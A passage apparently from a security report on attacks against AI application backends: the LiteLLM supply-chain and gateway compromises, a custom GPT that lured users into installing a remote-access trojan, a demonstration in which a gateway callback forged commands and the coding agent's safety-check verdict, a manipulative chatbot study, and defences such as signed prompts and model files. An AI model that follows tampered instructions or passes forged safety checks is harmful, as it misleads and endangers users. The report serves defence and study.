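An attacker can also tamper with software that many applications share. Attackers did this twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, the open-source relay. In March, attackers uploaded malicious versions to PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, PyPI's security team found that the attackers had used a token stolen through Trivy, a security scanner among LiteLLM's dependencies.

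LiteLLM's developers tightened their release process afterwards, but in October an intruder got through it again. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the company's own account by its engineer Wang (2026), traces the intrusion to a configuration file that LiteLLM accidentally published on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file, but nobody revoked the key. On 10 October, the intruder used the key to enter the tool and took a token that gave them the owner's rights over all of the company's code on GitHub. They then stole the tokens of two engineers.

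To publish a malicious version, the intruder first proposed a change that would make the release system fetch their own package. They couldn't get approval, so they used the owner's token to switch off the approval requirement. Normally, an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office also had to approve each release, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to allow more frequent releases. Any two engineers could start and approve one, and the intruder used a different engineer's token for each step.

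PyPI offered the package for under two hours on 21 October. LiteLLM's official pipeline had signed it, so someone who checked only the signature would have had no reason to reject it. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, since automated systems often download the same package many times.

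The package contained a credential stealer and a backdoor, which is a hidden way back into the machine. Singh (2026) explains in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that both ran every time Python started. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wang reports that on LiteLLM's internal systems, too, the intruder looked mainly for keys to model providers.

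None of these accounts describes altered answers, but the backdoor might have made them possible. An intruder who used it to return to a machine running a LiteLLM gateway could interfere with everything that passed through the gateway.

### What an administrator of a gateway can change

Researchers at Obsidian Security, a security company, have demonstrated such interference. *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that the company reported to LiteLLM's developers in February 2026. Someone with an ordinary account could combine them to create a key with more permissions than their role allowed, promote themselves to administrator and run their own code on the server. The developers released the last of the fixes on 25 April.

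After taking control of the server, the researchers installed a callback, a piece of code that LiteLLM runs on every request. Callbacks are a normal LiteLLM feature but do not appear in its administration pages. This one could read each question and rewrite each response. In the demonstration, a programmer used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through the gateway and typed only "hello". The callback replaced the model's response with a command, and when Claude Code ran it, the researchers gained control of the programmer's machine.

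Claude Code first sent the command to a model for a safety check. That request went through the same gateway, and the callback altered it to make the command appear safe. Fu and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments with a hostile relay.

Obsidian Security forged a command and did not try to change a web address. Changing an address would have been easier, since text meant for a person does not go through the safety check.

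The fixes stop ordinary users from becoming administrators, but real administrators keep nearly the same powers. They can still make the server run programs of their choice, which Obsidian Security calls a trade-off rather than a bug. It advises companies to treat an administrator's account as equivalent to control of the machine.

Strangers can sometimes obtain that role without a sophisticated attack. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a Wiz scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. About 290 of them (9.6%) either accepted a default master key, which is an administrator's credential, or required no login.

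Between April and June 2026, decoy gateways received more than 2,000 requests to change the address to which LiteLLM forwards questions, according to Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel*. Zenity Labs interprets these requests as attempts to make the gateway send its master key to the attackers' server. Someone with administrator access could also change the address for a model in use, sending customers' questions to a server that returns whatever answers that person chooses.

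### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. An AI-based tool played a part in the theft, though a smaller one than some headlines suggested. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted the next day, blamed an engineer's compromised laptop and did not mention AI. The fuller incident report of 3 November did mention the tool.

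*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives that report's timeline of the attack. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool that he found through a search engine. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and had him download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises wallet transactions.

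So the attackers used the tool to help them get from one employee's computer to two others. Constantin does not explain how. The tool might have run commands, revealed credentials or done something else. She opens by saying that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but according to her chronology they took control nine days later, using stolen credentials. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the incident report is preliminary and does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

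In the newspaper article *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal said that the AI tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed a model. He called the hack the first large incident in which the misuse of a victim's own AI tools is publicly documented.

The attackers appear to have used the AI tool rather than tampered with it, and nobody has reported that it gave Binance's staff false answers or sent its customers to malicious sites. The theft did involve a malicious download, but the engineer found it through a search engine.

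### A malicious assistant on the real ChatGPT site

In a September 2026 campaign, victims received malicious links from an assistant on a genuine website, although nobody had broken into anything. OpenAI lets people create custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, and publish them on chatgpt.com. Criminals created one called "Plus 5.6" and bought Google advertisements that appeared when people searched for "chatgpt".

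*Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026) describes a custom GPT that told users the service was unavailable and directed them to a "backup" page, which the criminals had built with Google's free website tool. The page imitated a check that visitors are human and asked them to paste a command into their computer. The command installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the machine.

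The security company Huntress responded to at least 40 incidents involving that backup page and confirmed that two of them came through a custom GPT. The other victims may have reached the page some other way. OpenAI removed the GPT after Huntress reported it, but the criminals soon made another.

To the user, this attack through a custom GPT looks much like one through a breached backend, but OpenAI could stop it by deleting the GPT and had no stolen password to revoke or altered database to restore. Criminals may also have less reason to break into a company's assistant when they can publish their own on a trusted site and advertise it.

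### Is this ordinary web security?

Commentators disagree about what the problem is in these cases, mostly over Lilli. D'Angelo, a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing LLM applications, considers the Lilli breach a failure of ordinary application security that happened to reach an AI system. Obsidian Security similarly writes that much of the AI industry is "inheriting old web bugs". CodeWall, by contrast, calls prompts a new high-value target that almost nobody protects as one. Jon Iwry, who wrote Wharton's account, compares an attack on prompts to a supply-chain compromise "at the level of reasoning itself".

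D'Angelo is right about how the agent got in. Security engineers have known for decades about the three precautions that were missing. A login requirement on the open endpoint would have blocked the agent, as would safer handling of field names. A narrower database permission might have limited the damage, since a feature that saves searches does not need to edit system prompts.

McKinsey's scanners and outside testers missed the flaw, as did ZAP, a widely used scanner that CodeWall also tried. This reveals a gap in ordinary testing that would have been just as dangerous in a payroll system, so it does not weaken D'Angelo's argument. He cites standard guidance that the usual protection for values does not cover the names of tables and columns.

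The argument that the breach was something new rests on what an intruder could have done next. D'Angelo largely accepts this argument but differs in emphasis. He writes that when a company stores prompts as editable data, anyone who can write to the database can change the model's behaviour without releasing new code.

The writable prompts added a real risk beyond that of an ordinary website breach. An intruder who can edit a website's database can also plant a malicious link, but they have to choose a page, and the staff who maintain it may see the change. A sentence added to Lilli's system prompt could have affected answers on any subject for tens of thousands of people who trusted the tool because it was their own firm's. The model might not have followed the instruction perfectly, but the experiments with altered system prompts suggest that it usually would have.

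Rai, who agrees with both sides, goes too far when he says traditional security frameworks have no category for prompt tampering. Security textbooks have long listed integrity, meaning protection against unauthorised changes, beside confidentiality. Companies' failure to apply this protection to prompts may be new.

There is little evidence that few companies watch for changes to their prompts. CodeWall asserts that prompts rarely have access controls, version histories or monitoring, but it offers no survey and it sells security testing. The Lilli case doesn't support the claim either, because McKinsey has not said whether it kept earlier versions of Lilli's prompts or would have received an alert about a change. The case does support the claim that writable prompts add a risk.

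The Grok incident better supports those who want prompts treated separately. xAI described no SQL injection or open endpoint, and someone bypassed its existing review process, which fixing web flaws would not have prevented. The LiteLLM incidents fit D'Angelo's view more closely because they began with an unrevoked key and missing permission checks. A company that followed only his advice would keep out most of the intruders in these reports, but it might not notice what an intruder who still got in had changed.

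### Why silent tampering may go unreported

Attackers are not known to have shown an application's users a malicious link in any of the break-ins described here. Such attacks may be rare, or they may go unnoticed or unreported.

Some of these attacks probably go unreported. A customer who enters a password on a copied login page may discover the theft weeks later and blame an email. Customers who suspect the assistant may be unable to reproduce its answer, especially if the attacker has since restored the original prompt. Liu and colleagues found relays that altered commands, but only by searching for them.

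Investigators also tend to concentrate on what an intruder took. McKinsey's statement about Lilli is one example, and Wharton describes another. In early 2026, the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three unprotected databases containing 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the chatbots and voice agents of Sears Home Services, an American repair company. Wharton's account covers the risks of identity theft, phishing and voice cloning, but not whether a stranger could have edited anything the chatbots used. Breach-notification laws encourage this focus because they generally apply to personal data, which a system prompt usually doesn't contain.

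Employees may have their own reasons to keep quiet. Segal points out in The Jerusalem Post that an engineer who reported running malware during a fake job interview would be admitting to looking for another job. He does not suggest that this happened at Binance.

Other evidence suggests that attackers mostly have goals other than misleading users. The intruder at LiteLLM looked for keys to model providers. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers stole credentials, mined cryptocurrency and ran commands on decoy gateways and tool servers run by Wiz. Some also attempted prompt injection, so they wanted to change what a model does, but these decoys, like Lenhard's, had no customers to mislead.

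A simple calculation shows how much the lack of reports can tell us. Suppose that each hijacking has the same probability, q, of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that N hijackings all stay hidden is then:

(1 − q)^N

If each hijacking had a 5% chance of being publicly reported, the chance that all of them would stay hidden would be about 50% for fourteen hijackings and about 5% for sixty. If the chance of a report were 50%, even five hijackings would all stay hidden only 3% of the time. Nobody has measured this chance, and it surely varies. It would be high for a crude change to a public bot such as Grok, or for a link that emptied thousands of bank accounts, and low for a link that appeared only when a few chosen people asked a certain question. The lack of reports is therefore fair evidence against a large wave of crude attacks but weak evidence against a small number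 of careful ones, though it gives no reason to believe that careful attacks have happened.

The table gives the answers to the four questions for each case, including the demonstration and the custom GPT.

| Case | How the attacker got in | What they could write to | Did answers change? | Did users receive malicious links? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilli, February 2026 | SQL injection through an endpoint without a login | System prompts, and possibly documents | No evidence of it | No evidence of it |
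| Grok, May 2025 | Someone bypassed xAI's review of prompt changes | The prompt for replies on X | Yes, in public | None reported |
| LiteLLM packages, March 2026 | A token stolen through Trivy | Software published under LiteLLM's name | None reported | None reported |
| LiteLLM packages, October 2026 | An unrevoked key, then stolen GitHub tokens | LiteLLM's code and releases, with a backdoor into machines that ran them | None reported | None reported |
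| Obsidian Security's LiteLLM demonstration | Three flaws open to an ordinary user | Every response passing through the gateway | Yes, in the researchers' own test | No, the researchers forged a command |
| Binance, October 2026 | A tampered developer tool and a fake job interview | Developers' systems and, later, wallet transactions | None reported | None reported from the AI tool |
| Custom GPT, September 2026 | No break-in | The instructions of the attacker's own assistant | No, it was malicious from the start | Yes, with two incidents confirmed |

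## How people treat links in AI answers, and what they can check

A hijacked link sends people who open it to a harmful page, and it can make a false answer more convincing even to those who don't. Researchers have studied both clicking and trust, mostly with the source links that assistants attach to factual answers.

### Links and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were either relevant web pages or random ones from earlier participants' questions.

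Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random. But the direct comparison of random citations with none covers only answers whose citations people checked, and the difference was not significant. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

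*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 4,927 US adults read answers from Google's AI search to nine set questions on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Source links raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust in those answers was 0.02 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

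The replaced links imitate link hijacking fairly well, since an attacker would also change one link and leave the rest of the answer alone. An attacker's link would work and look relevant, so readers would have even less reason to notice it. Both experiments found modest effects, so they don't show that links persuade people to believe things they would otherwise reject. Li and Aral's results are better evidence that a bad link reduces trust in an answer very little.

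The way an assistant displays its sources may matter too. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to research a controversial subject with a chatbot and write a short essay. Participants who saw sources in a sidebar shifted more towards agreeing with the claims they read about than those who saw no sources. This was one of dozens of comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

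In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to help chatbot users judge accuracy, people valued sources as evidence they could inspect, but sources alone were not enough for them to assess an answer. Some interviewees suggested showing the relevant passage from the source. That would help users catch claims the model made up, but if an intruder had edited a bank's help article, the quoted passage would match the false answer.

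### How often people open source links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reported a 1% click rate for the sources in Google's AI summaries, based on the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. The true rate could be somewhat higher because Pew counted clicks on only the first three sources in each summary, and because it collected the summaries in April, when some may have differed from the ones people had seen.

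People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when a summary appeared, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the same team (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap remained after they accounted for search wording and individual habits. They could not establish the cause, because people who get summaries may be asking different kinds of questions.

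For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States and randomly assigned some of them a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries for two weeks. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. A later article in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, reports a 39.8% reduction. The summaries themselves therefore make people less likely to visit other sites, where they might discover that an answer is wrong.

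Clicks from chatbots are also uncommon. The trade news site PPC Land describes a 2026 study by Shi, Zhu and Gu of US households' browsing over ten months. Among households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% made no visits to outside sites that the researchers could trace to it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) discusses a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The two measures are very different, but both suggest that a minority of users make most of the clicks.

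People may not check references even when their task calls for it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students seldom opened the references, yet their average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the assistants.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
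|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Visits to Google pages with an AI summary that led to a click on a cited source | 1% |
| PPC Land, on Shi, Zhu and Gu | ChatGPT sessions that led to a visit to an outside site | 5.2% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Click rate for ChatGPT, the highest of the nine assistants | About 12% |
| He and Liu | Clicks on sources per person, over a conversation of at least four questions | 0.32 to 0.85, depending on the display |
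| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations where the person moved the mouse over one to see its address | 9.8% |

Li and Aral also report clicks, but they counted every click on the page, including those on the rating questions, so their figures do not measure how many people opened a link.

### A reset link is different from a citation

At a click rate of 1%, an attacker whose link appeared in 10,000 answers would get only 100 visits. But that rate is probably a poor estimate for the bank's customer. Most readers can do without a citation because it supports an answer they already have, while a customer who asks where to reset a password has to open a page to do it.

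None of these studies measured clicks on such links separately. Li and Aral ran 11,372 real searches in each of seven countries and found Google summaries for 49% of questions but only 4% of searches for a specific website. The click rate for a reset link is therefore probably much higher than 1%, though nobody has measured it.

Low click rates also leave false answers unchecked. An altered assistant could give the wrong phone number for the bank's fraud department, or the wrong account number for a payment, and the customer could be harmed without opening a link. The attacker could leave genuine source links in place, which might make the answer slightly more convincing. In Pew Research Center's data, people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

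Noticing one bad link may not make people more cautious either. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants' trust in the next few answers did not fall significantly after they looked at the address of a random citation. People checked only 193 answers in the whole experiment, so this result is based on few cases.

### Chatbots that manipulate people

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could get users to reveal personal data. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, each of which paired one of three open-weight models with one of four system prompts. One prompt was harmless. The other three told the model to seek personal information by asking openly, by helping the user first and then asking, or by also offering sympathy and sharing stories.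 An intruder who can edit an assistant's system prompt could make the same kind of change.

More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal data, compared with 24% of those given an ordinary form that promised a more personal conversation in return. The chatbots that asked for data openly or helped users first collected the most, but they also made people suspicious. Users showed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with chatbots that asked openly and 19% of those with chatbots that helped first.

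The sympathetic chatbot collected less data than these two but far more than the harmless one. No user reported discomfort with it, and users trusted it about as much as the harmless one. The paper's abstract calls it the most effective approach, which is true only if avoiding suspicion matters more than the amount of data collected.

These results may not predict what a bank's customers would do. Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, which are much less sensitive than a password. They had also joined a paid university study, so they may have felt safe. Customers have more to lose, but they also expect a bank to ask who they are.

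Other experiments study manipulation more broadly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, covers nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs or behaviour change on questions of public policy, finance and health. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tests warnings against manipulation. Participants see 28 messages from an assistant, ten of them scripted to manipulate, and the researchers record how often people choose the option the script favours.

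No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to a hijacked link in an assistant they already use and trust. Such a test could give participants a familiar assistant and send a random half of them to a harmless copy of the expected page. It would need to record clicks and login attempts separately, because many people might open the link without trying to log in.

### How far phishing studies carry over

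Phishing studies are the nearest substitute for research on how people treat links in AI answers. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), researchers sent employees more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails during 2024 and recorded unsafe behaviour, such as clicking a link, downloading an attachment or submitting personal information.

Phishing research probably applies fairly well to what people do on a copied login page, since the page can look the same however they reached it, but it applies less well to whether they click the link. A phishing email is unsolicited and often has suspicious features, such as an odd sender or a sudden deadline. A hijacked link comes in reply to the customer's own question, on the bank's own site, so click rates from email studies probably understate the danger.

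The same difference limits what anti-phishing training can do. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025) describes an experiment with 409 people in which reminders based on videos and interactive examples worked best, and their effects lasted at least another six months. A customer with a hijacked link has no email to examine, so practice at spotting suspicious emails would not help, though practice at reading web addresses would.

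### What the bank's customer can check

Before opening a link, the customer can check the registered name in its address, which comes just before an ending such as ".com" and the first single slash. Whoever owns that name can put anything in front of it, including the name of the bank. Criminals also register names that differ from the real one by a letter or add a word such as "secure". But an unfamiliar name isn't proof of fraud, because some banks use several domains.

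A link with a familiar name can also be unsafe. Some legitimate sites have pages that redirect visitors to another address, so the customer should check the address bar again after the page loads. Criminals can also publish on shared hosting services, as the makers of the malicious custom GPT did when they built their fake page with Google's website tool.

It is safer for the customer to ignore the supplied link and look for the reset page through the bank's official app or a bookmark saved earlier. This works even if they are bad at judging addresses. It is less useful for a site they have never visited, such as a download page for new software. Using a search engine instead has its own risks, and a Binance engineer found a tampered developer tool that way.

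Passkeys protect people even if they open a fake login page. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The customer's device or password manager keeps the private key and the bank's domain, and the bank keeps the matching public key. At login, the bank sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the private key. The browser lets a page use the passkey only if the page's domain matches the stored one, so a copy of the login page on another domain cannot get a valid signature.

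Password managers offer weaker protection on the same principle. They don't normally fill in a saved password on the wrong domain, but a customer can still copy and paste it.

Both tools can fail in the password reset example. If the customer never saved the forgotten password, the password manager's failure to fill it in is no warning, because it would have nothing to fill in on the real page either. The fake page can ask for an account number, a date of birth and the code that the bank sends by text message, which may be enough for a criminal to reset the real password. Passkeys prevent this only if the bank no longer accepts passwords or weaker methods of account recovery. Neither tool helps if the page installs malware or persuades the customer to send money to the wrong account.

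Browsers also warn people about addresses on lists of known malicious pages. These lists often miss new addresses, and people may take longer to report a link that only a few customers see. A warning is a good reason for caution, but a link without one may still be malicious.

Asking the assistant to confirm its own link proves little, because the same backend produces the second answer. A false address in the system prompt or the help article is still there, and altered post-processing code can rewrite the confirmation too. The value of a confirmation depends on how likely it would be if the link were bad:

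odds after confirmation = odds before × a / b

The odds here are the odds of a bad link, *a* is the probability that the assistant confirms a bad link, and *b* is the probability that it confirms a good one. In an invented example, the initial chance of a bad link is 1%, *a* is 95% and *b* is 99%. The assistant's confirmation lowers that chance only to 0.96%. Confirmation from a separate source that confirms bad links just 5% of the time would instead lower it to about 0.05%.

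Another company's assistant is a more independent check, but it may use the same model or find a false page the attacker has planted on the web. The phone number printed on the customer's bank card is a better check, because an intruder in the assistant's backend can't change it.

### After following a bad link

The right response depends on what the customer did on the page. A customer who only opened it should close it without entering or downloading anything. The risk is usually small if their browser is up to date.

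A customer who entered a password should change it through the official app or a known web address. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also advises changing it on every other account that uses the same password. The customer should check for new payees and for altered contact details, which an intruder could use to get back in. If they gave away card details or a security code, or sent money, they should call the bank at once, because it may still be able to block the card or stop the payment.

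The US Federal Trade Commission advises people who may have downloaded harmful software to update their security software, run a scan and remove anything it identifies as a problem. They should change their passwords on a different device, since malware could record the new ones. If they ran a command that gave someone remote control, they should disconnect the computer from the internet and get expert help, because a clean scan does not prove the intruder has gone.

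The customer should also tell the bank that the link came from its assistant, using the phone or the app's secure messages rather than the assistant itself. A screenshot, the link's full address, the exact question and the time would help the bank find the answer in its records, which matters because the assistant may give a correct link when staff repeat the question.

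## Provider defences that detect or contain changes

The application's operator can look for tampering before customers see a bad link and report it, and can also limit what an intruder can change. Each defence protects only some parts of the backend, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

| Defence | Part it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate write permissions | System prompt and index | Recommended; standard practice in other software |
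| Signed prompt versions | System prompt | Several published designs |
| Signed model files | Weights, settings and chat template | In use at NVIDIA and IBM |
| Template comparison | Chat template | A working tool, with no measured detection rate |
| Logs an intruder cannot edit | Any part whose output the log records | Official guidance recommends logging prompt changes |
| Recomputed embeddings | Index | Tested against forged vectors |
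| Test questions | The whole chain | A formula gives the detection rate; experiments show that hidden triggers escape |
| Link controls | The finished answer | In use at OpenAI to prevent data leaks |

### Permissions and signed prompts

In the Lilli breach, a feature that saved employees' searches gave an outsider enough database access to rewrite system prompts. A bank can prevent this in its own chat assistant by using separate database accounts. The account behind the chat page could save customers' messages and read prompts but not change them, and a different account would publish new prompts. An intruder who exploited the chat page might still steal conversations but couldn't give the assistant new instructions.

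NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* recommends the same approach for document stores, with restrictions on who can add material and what format and content they can add. No experiment backs this advice, though the principle is old and well established. These restrictions don't stop someone who steals an authorised account. The intruder at LiteLLM used the owner's token to switch off the approval requirement, so the account that sets the approval rules needs particular protection.

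Signatures can protect a prompt even if an intruder gains write access to the database. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) computes a signature, σ, for each piece of a prompt:

σ = Sign(SK, H(C || M))

C is the text, M is information about it, such as its source, and || joins the two. H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that changes if the input does. SK is a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

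*A2AS* (2025) similarly checks a prompt's hash before the model reads it. If the check fails, the operator can reject the prompt and log the full request. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) extends signing to the prompts that agents write for themselves, linking each one to the prompt it came from.

These designs mainly address prompt injection. Whether they also stop an intruder depends on where the private key is kept. If the application signs prompts as it runs, an intruder on its server can sign false ones. But a system prompt changes rarely, so staff can sign each new version on a separate machine and give the server only the public key. An intruder who could edit the prompt database could not then make a false prompt pass the check, but one who controlled the server's code could remove the check.

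The signed information should include a version number, and the server should reject any version older than the current one. Otherwise, an intruder could bring back an outdated prompt whose signature is still valid. Keeping every approved version also lets the bank restore one after an attack.

Publishing prompts can help outsiders notice changes. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared a series of dated official prompts with leaked copies, and the two differed sharply on how the prompts had changed. An official series is therefore a much better baseline than leaks, but it doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use.

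### Signed model files

A bank that runs an open-weight model can check the model's files against the publisher's signature. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, is a common format for this. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain that the publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the list. The list can cover the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The bank verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes of its own copies and compares them with the list.

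*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads the model, chooses it for an application or builds another model from it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, 2025) adds that the best time to check is immediately before the server loads the files into memory. A bank that checked only at download would miss a file that an intruder changed on its server a month later.

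NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the signatures on its Granite models. These examples suggest that signing is practical for large publishers, but they do not show how many users check the signatures or how many attacks the checks have stopped.

An attacker with a leaked key can sign a malicious file. Short-lived signing certificates reduce this risk. A public record of signatures can also help, because a publisher can search it for signatures it did not make. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes one such record, Rekor. A valid signature also does not guarantee that the signed model behaves well. LiteLLM's malicious October release had a valid signature from the company's own pipeline.

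Another problem is that many people run a different file from the one the developer signed, because they use quantised models, whose weights someone has compressed by storing them less precisely. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that whoever compresses a model can sign the result, but a dishonest person could sign a backdoored file just as easily. A stronger check is to repeat the compression from the signed original and compare the hashes.

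The published information rarely makes this possible. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the process exactly. However, the missing information was often recoverable. For four repositories that disclosed most of their settings, they worked out the rest and reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor.

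A bank can avoid relying on an unknown intermediary by compressing the signed original in-house and keeping the hash of the result. This is more work than downloading an already compressed file.

### Comparing chat templates

A chat template is readable text, so a bank can compare it line by line with the original. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two model files, compares their hashes and shows any added or removed lines. It can also run automatically and stop a release when the templates differ. The original must come from the model's developer, because a copy from whoever republished the file might contain the same backdoor.

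The tool flags every difference, including legitimate ones, and Fogel and colleagues consider the resulting false alarms impractical to handle on a large scale. The problem should be smaller for a single bank, where staff can review the differences once, approve the customised template and compare later copies with it.

Hugging Face's scanners missed the altered templates. Fogel and colleagues suggest that such sites search for code that checks the user's message for a particular phrase and then adds system-level instructions. They say this scan would have caught both of the altered files they evaluated, but that an attacker who expected it could disguise the code. They report no detection rate for this scan.

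### Logs an intruder cannot edit

Logs help the bank discover a change and later work out whom it affected. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, covers changes to prompts as well as to software. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), developers following the code should log changes to system prompts and other settings, make that log accessible and release hashes of model components.

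An ordinary log is of little use if the intruder can rewrite it. One protection is a hash chain, in which each new record, r_i, gets a hash that also depends on the previous record's hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

If someone changes an old record in a hash chain, its hash and all the later ones no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the bank must regularly copy the latest hash to a system the intruder cannot reach. *VCT* (2026) applies hash chains and signatures to conversations with LLMs, so someone who receives a shared conversation can detect whether anyone has replaced, reordered or deleted part of it.

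A hash chain protects records only after the system has written them. An intruder in the post-processing code can change a link and then log the original answer as if the customer had received it. The bank therefore needs records from more than one place. If the model server logs the raw answer, R_L, and a separate gateway logs the final answer, R_A, an intruder who controls only the code between them cannot change the answer without making the two records differ. The logging accounts should be able to add records but not edit or delete them.

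These logs contain customers' questions, which may be private. For many checks, the bank can store only the links in each answer and hashes of the prompt, model file and passages that produced it.

### Checking the index

For each passage in the index, the bank should record the source document, its version, who added it and when. If staff discover a false address in one passage, they can then find everything else that came from the same account.

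NVIDIA also suggests looking for entries with unusual embeddings and sending them for manual review. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) tested two standard anomaly detectors on altered embeddings. They often caught crude changes but did no better than guessing against small rotations. The altered embeddings concealed stolen data, so the results do not measure how well such detectors find false pages, but they suggest that a careful forger could create entries the detectors would miss.

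A more direct check is to recompute the embedding from the stored text. Suppose an intruder stores a false page under the vector (0.8, 0.6), which matches the customer's password question exactly, but the page's text really embeds to (0.28, 0.96). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine between them is:

0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80

An untampered entry would give 1. With its true vector, the false page would score only 0.80 against the question, below the genuine help page's 0.96.

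In practice, the same model can give very slightly different vectors on different hardware, and databases often compress vectors to save space. An operator might therefore accept anything close to 1, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, show that this gives an attacker room to move a page up the ranking. For a question q, they define the margin m(q) as the angle from the question to the nearest competing passage, minus the angle from the question to the right passage. If the check accepts any cosine of at least τ, an attacker can put a competing passage first when:

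m(q) < arccos τ

In the bank's case, the false page's true vector is about 36.9° from the question's vector, and the genuine page's is about 16.3° from it. The intruder must therefore rotate the false page's vector more than about 20.6° towards the question's to outrank the genuine page. The cosine of 20.6° is 0.936, so a check with a threshold of 0.90 would allow enough rotation, while a threshold of 0.95 would prevent it.

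Real margins are usually much smaller. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested two embedding models on thousands of questions for which the right passage originally ranked first. Even with a threshold of 0.999, an attacker could have displaced that passage for 25% of questions with one model and 17% with the other. These figures assume that the attacker knows the exact question and can promote whichever passage is closest. Promoting one particular off-topic passage was harder, and at the 0.999 threshold it reached the top three results for only 2% of questions. At a threshold of about 0.90, it did so for 94%, and the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 39%.

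Compressed indexes need even more tolerance. In an index of 57,638 documents, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis altered one entry for each of 60 questions. Every altered entry passed a tolerance check, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the questions. They instead propose recomputing each vector, compressing it the same way and comparing the codes. This check allows a difference only where the recomputed value falls on the border between two codes, and it then replaces the stored code with the recomputed one. The check detected and removed all 60 alterations.

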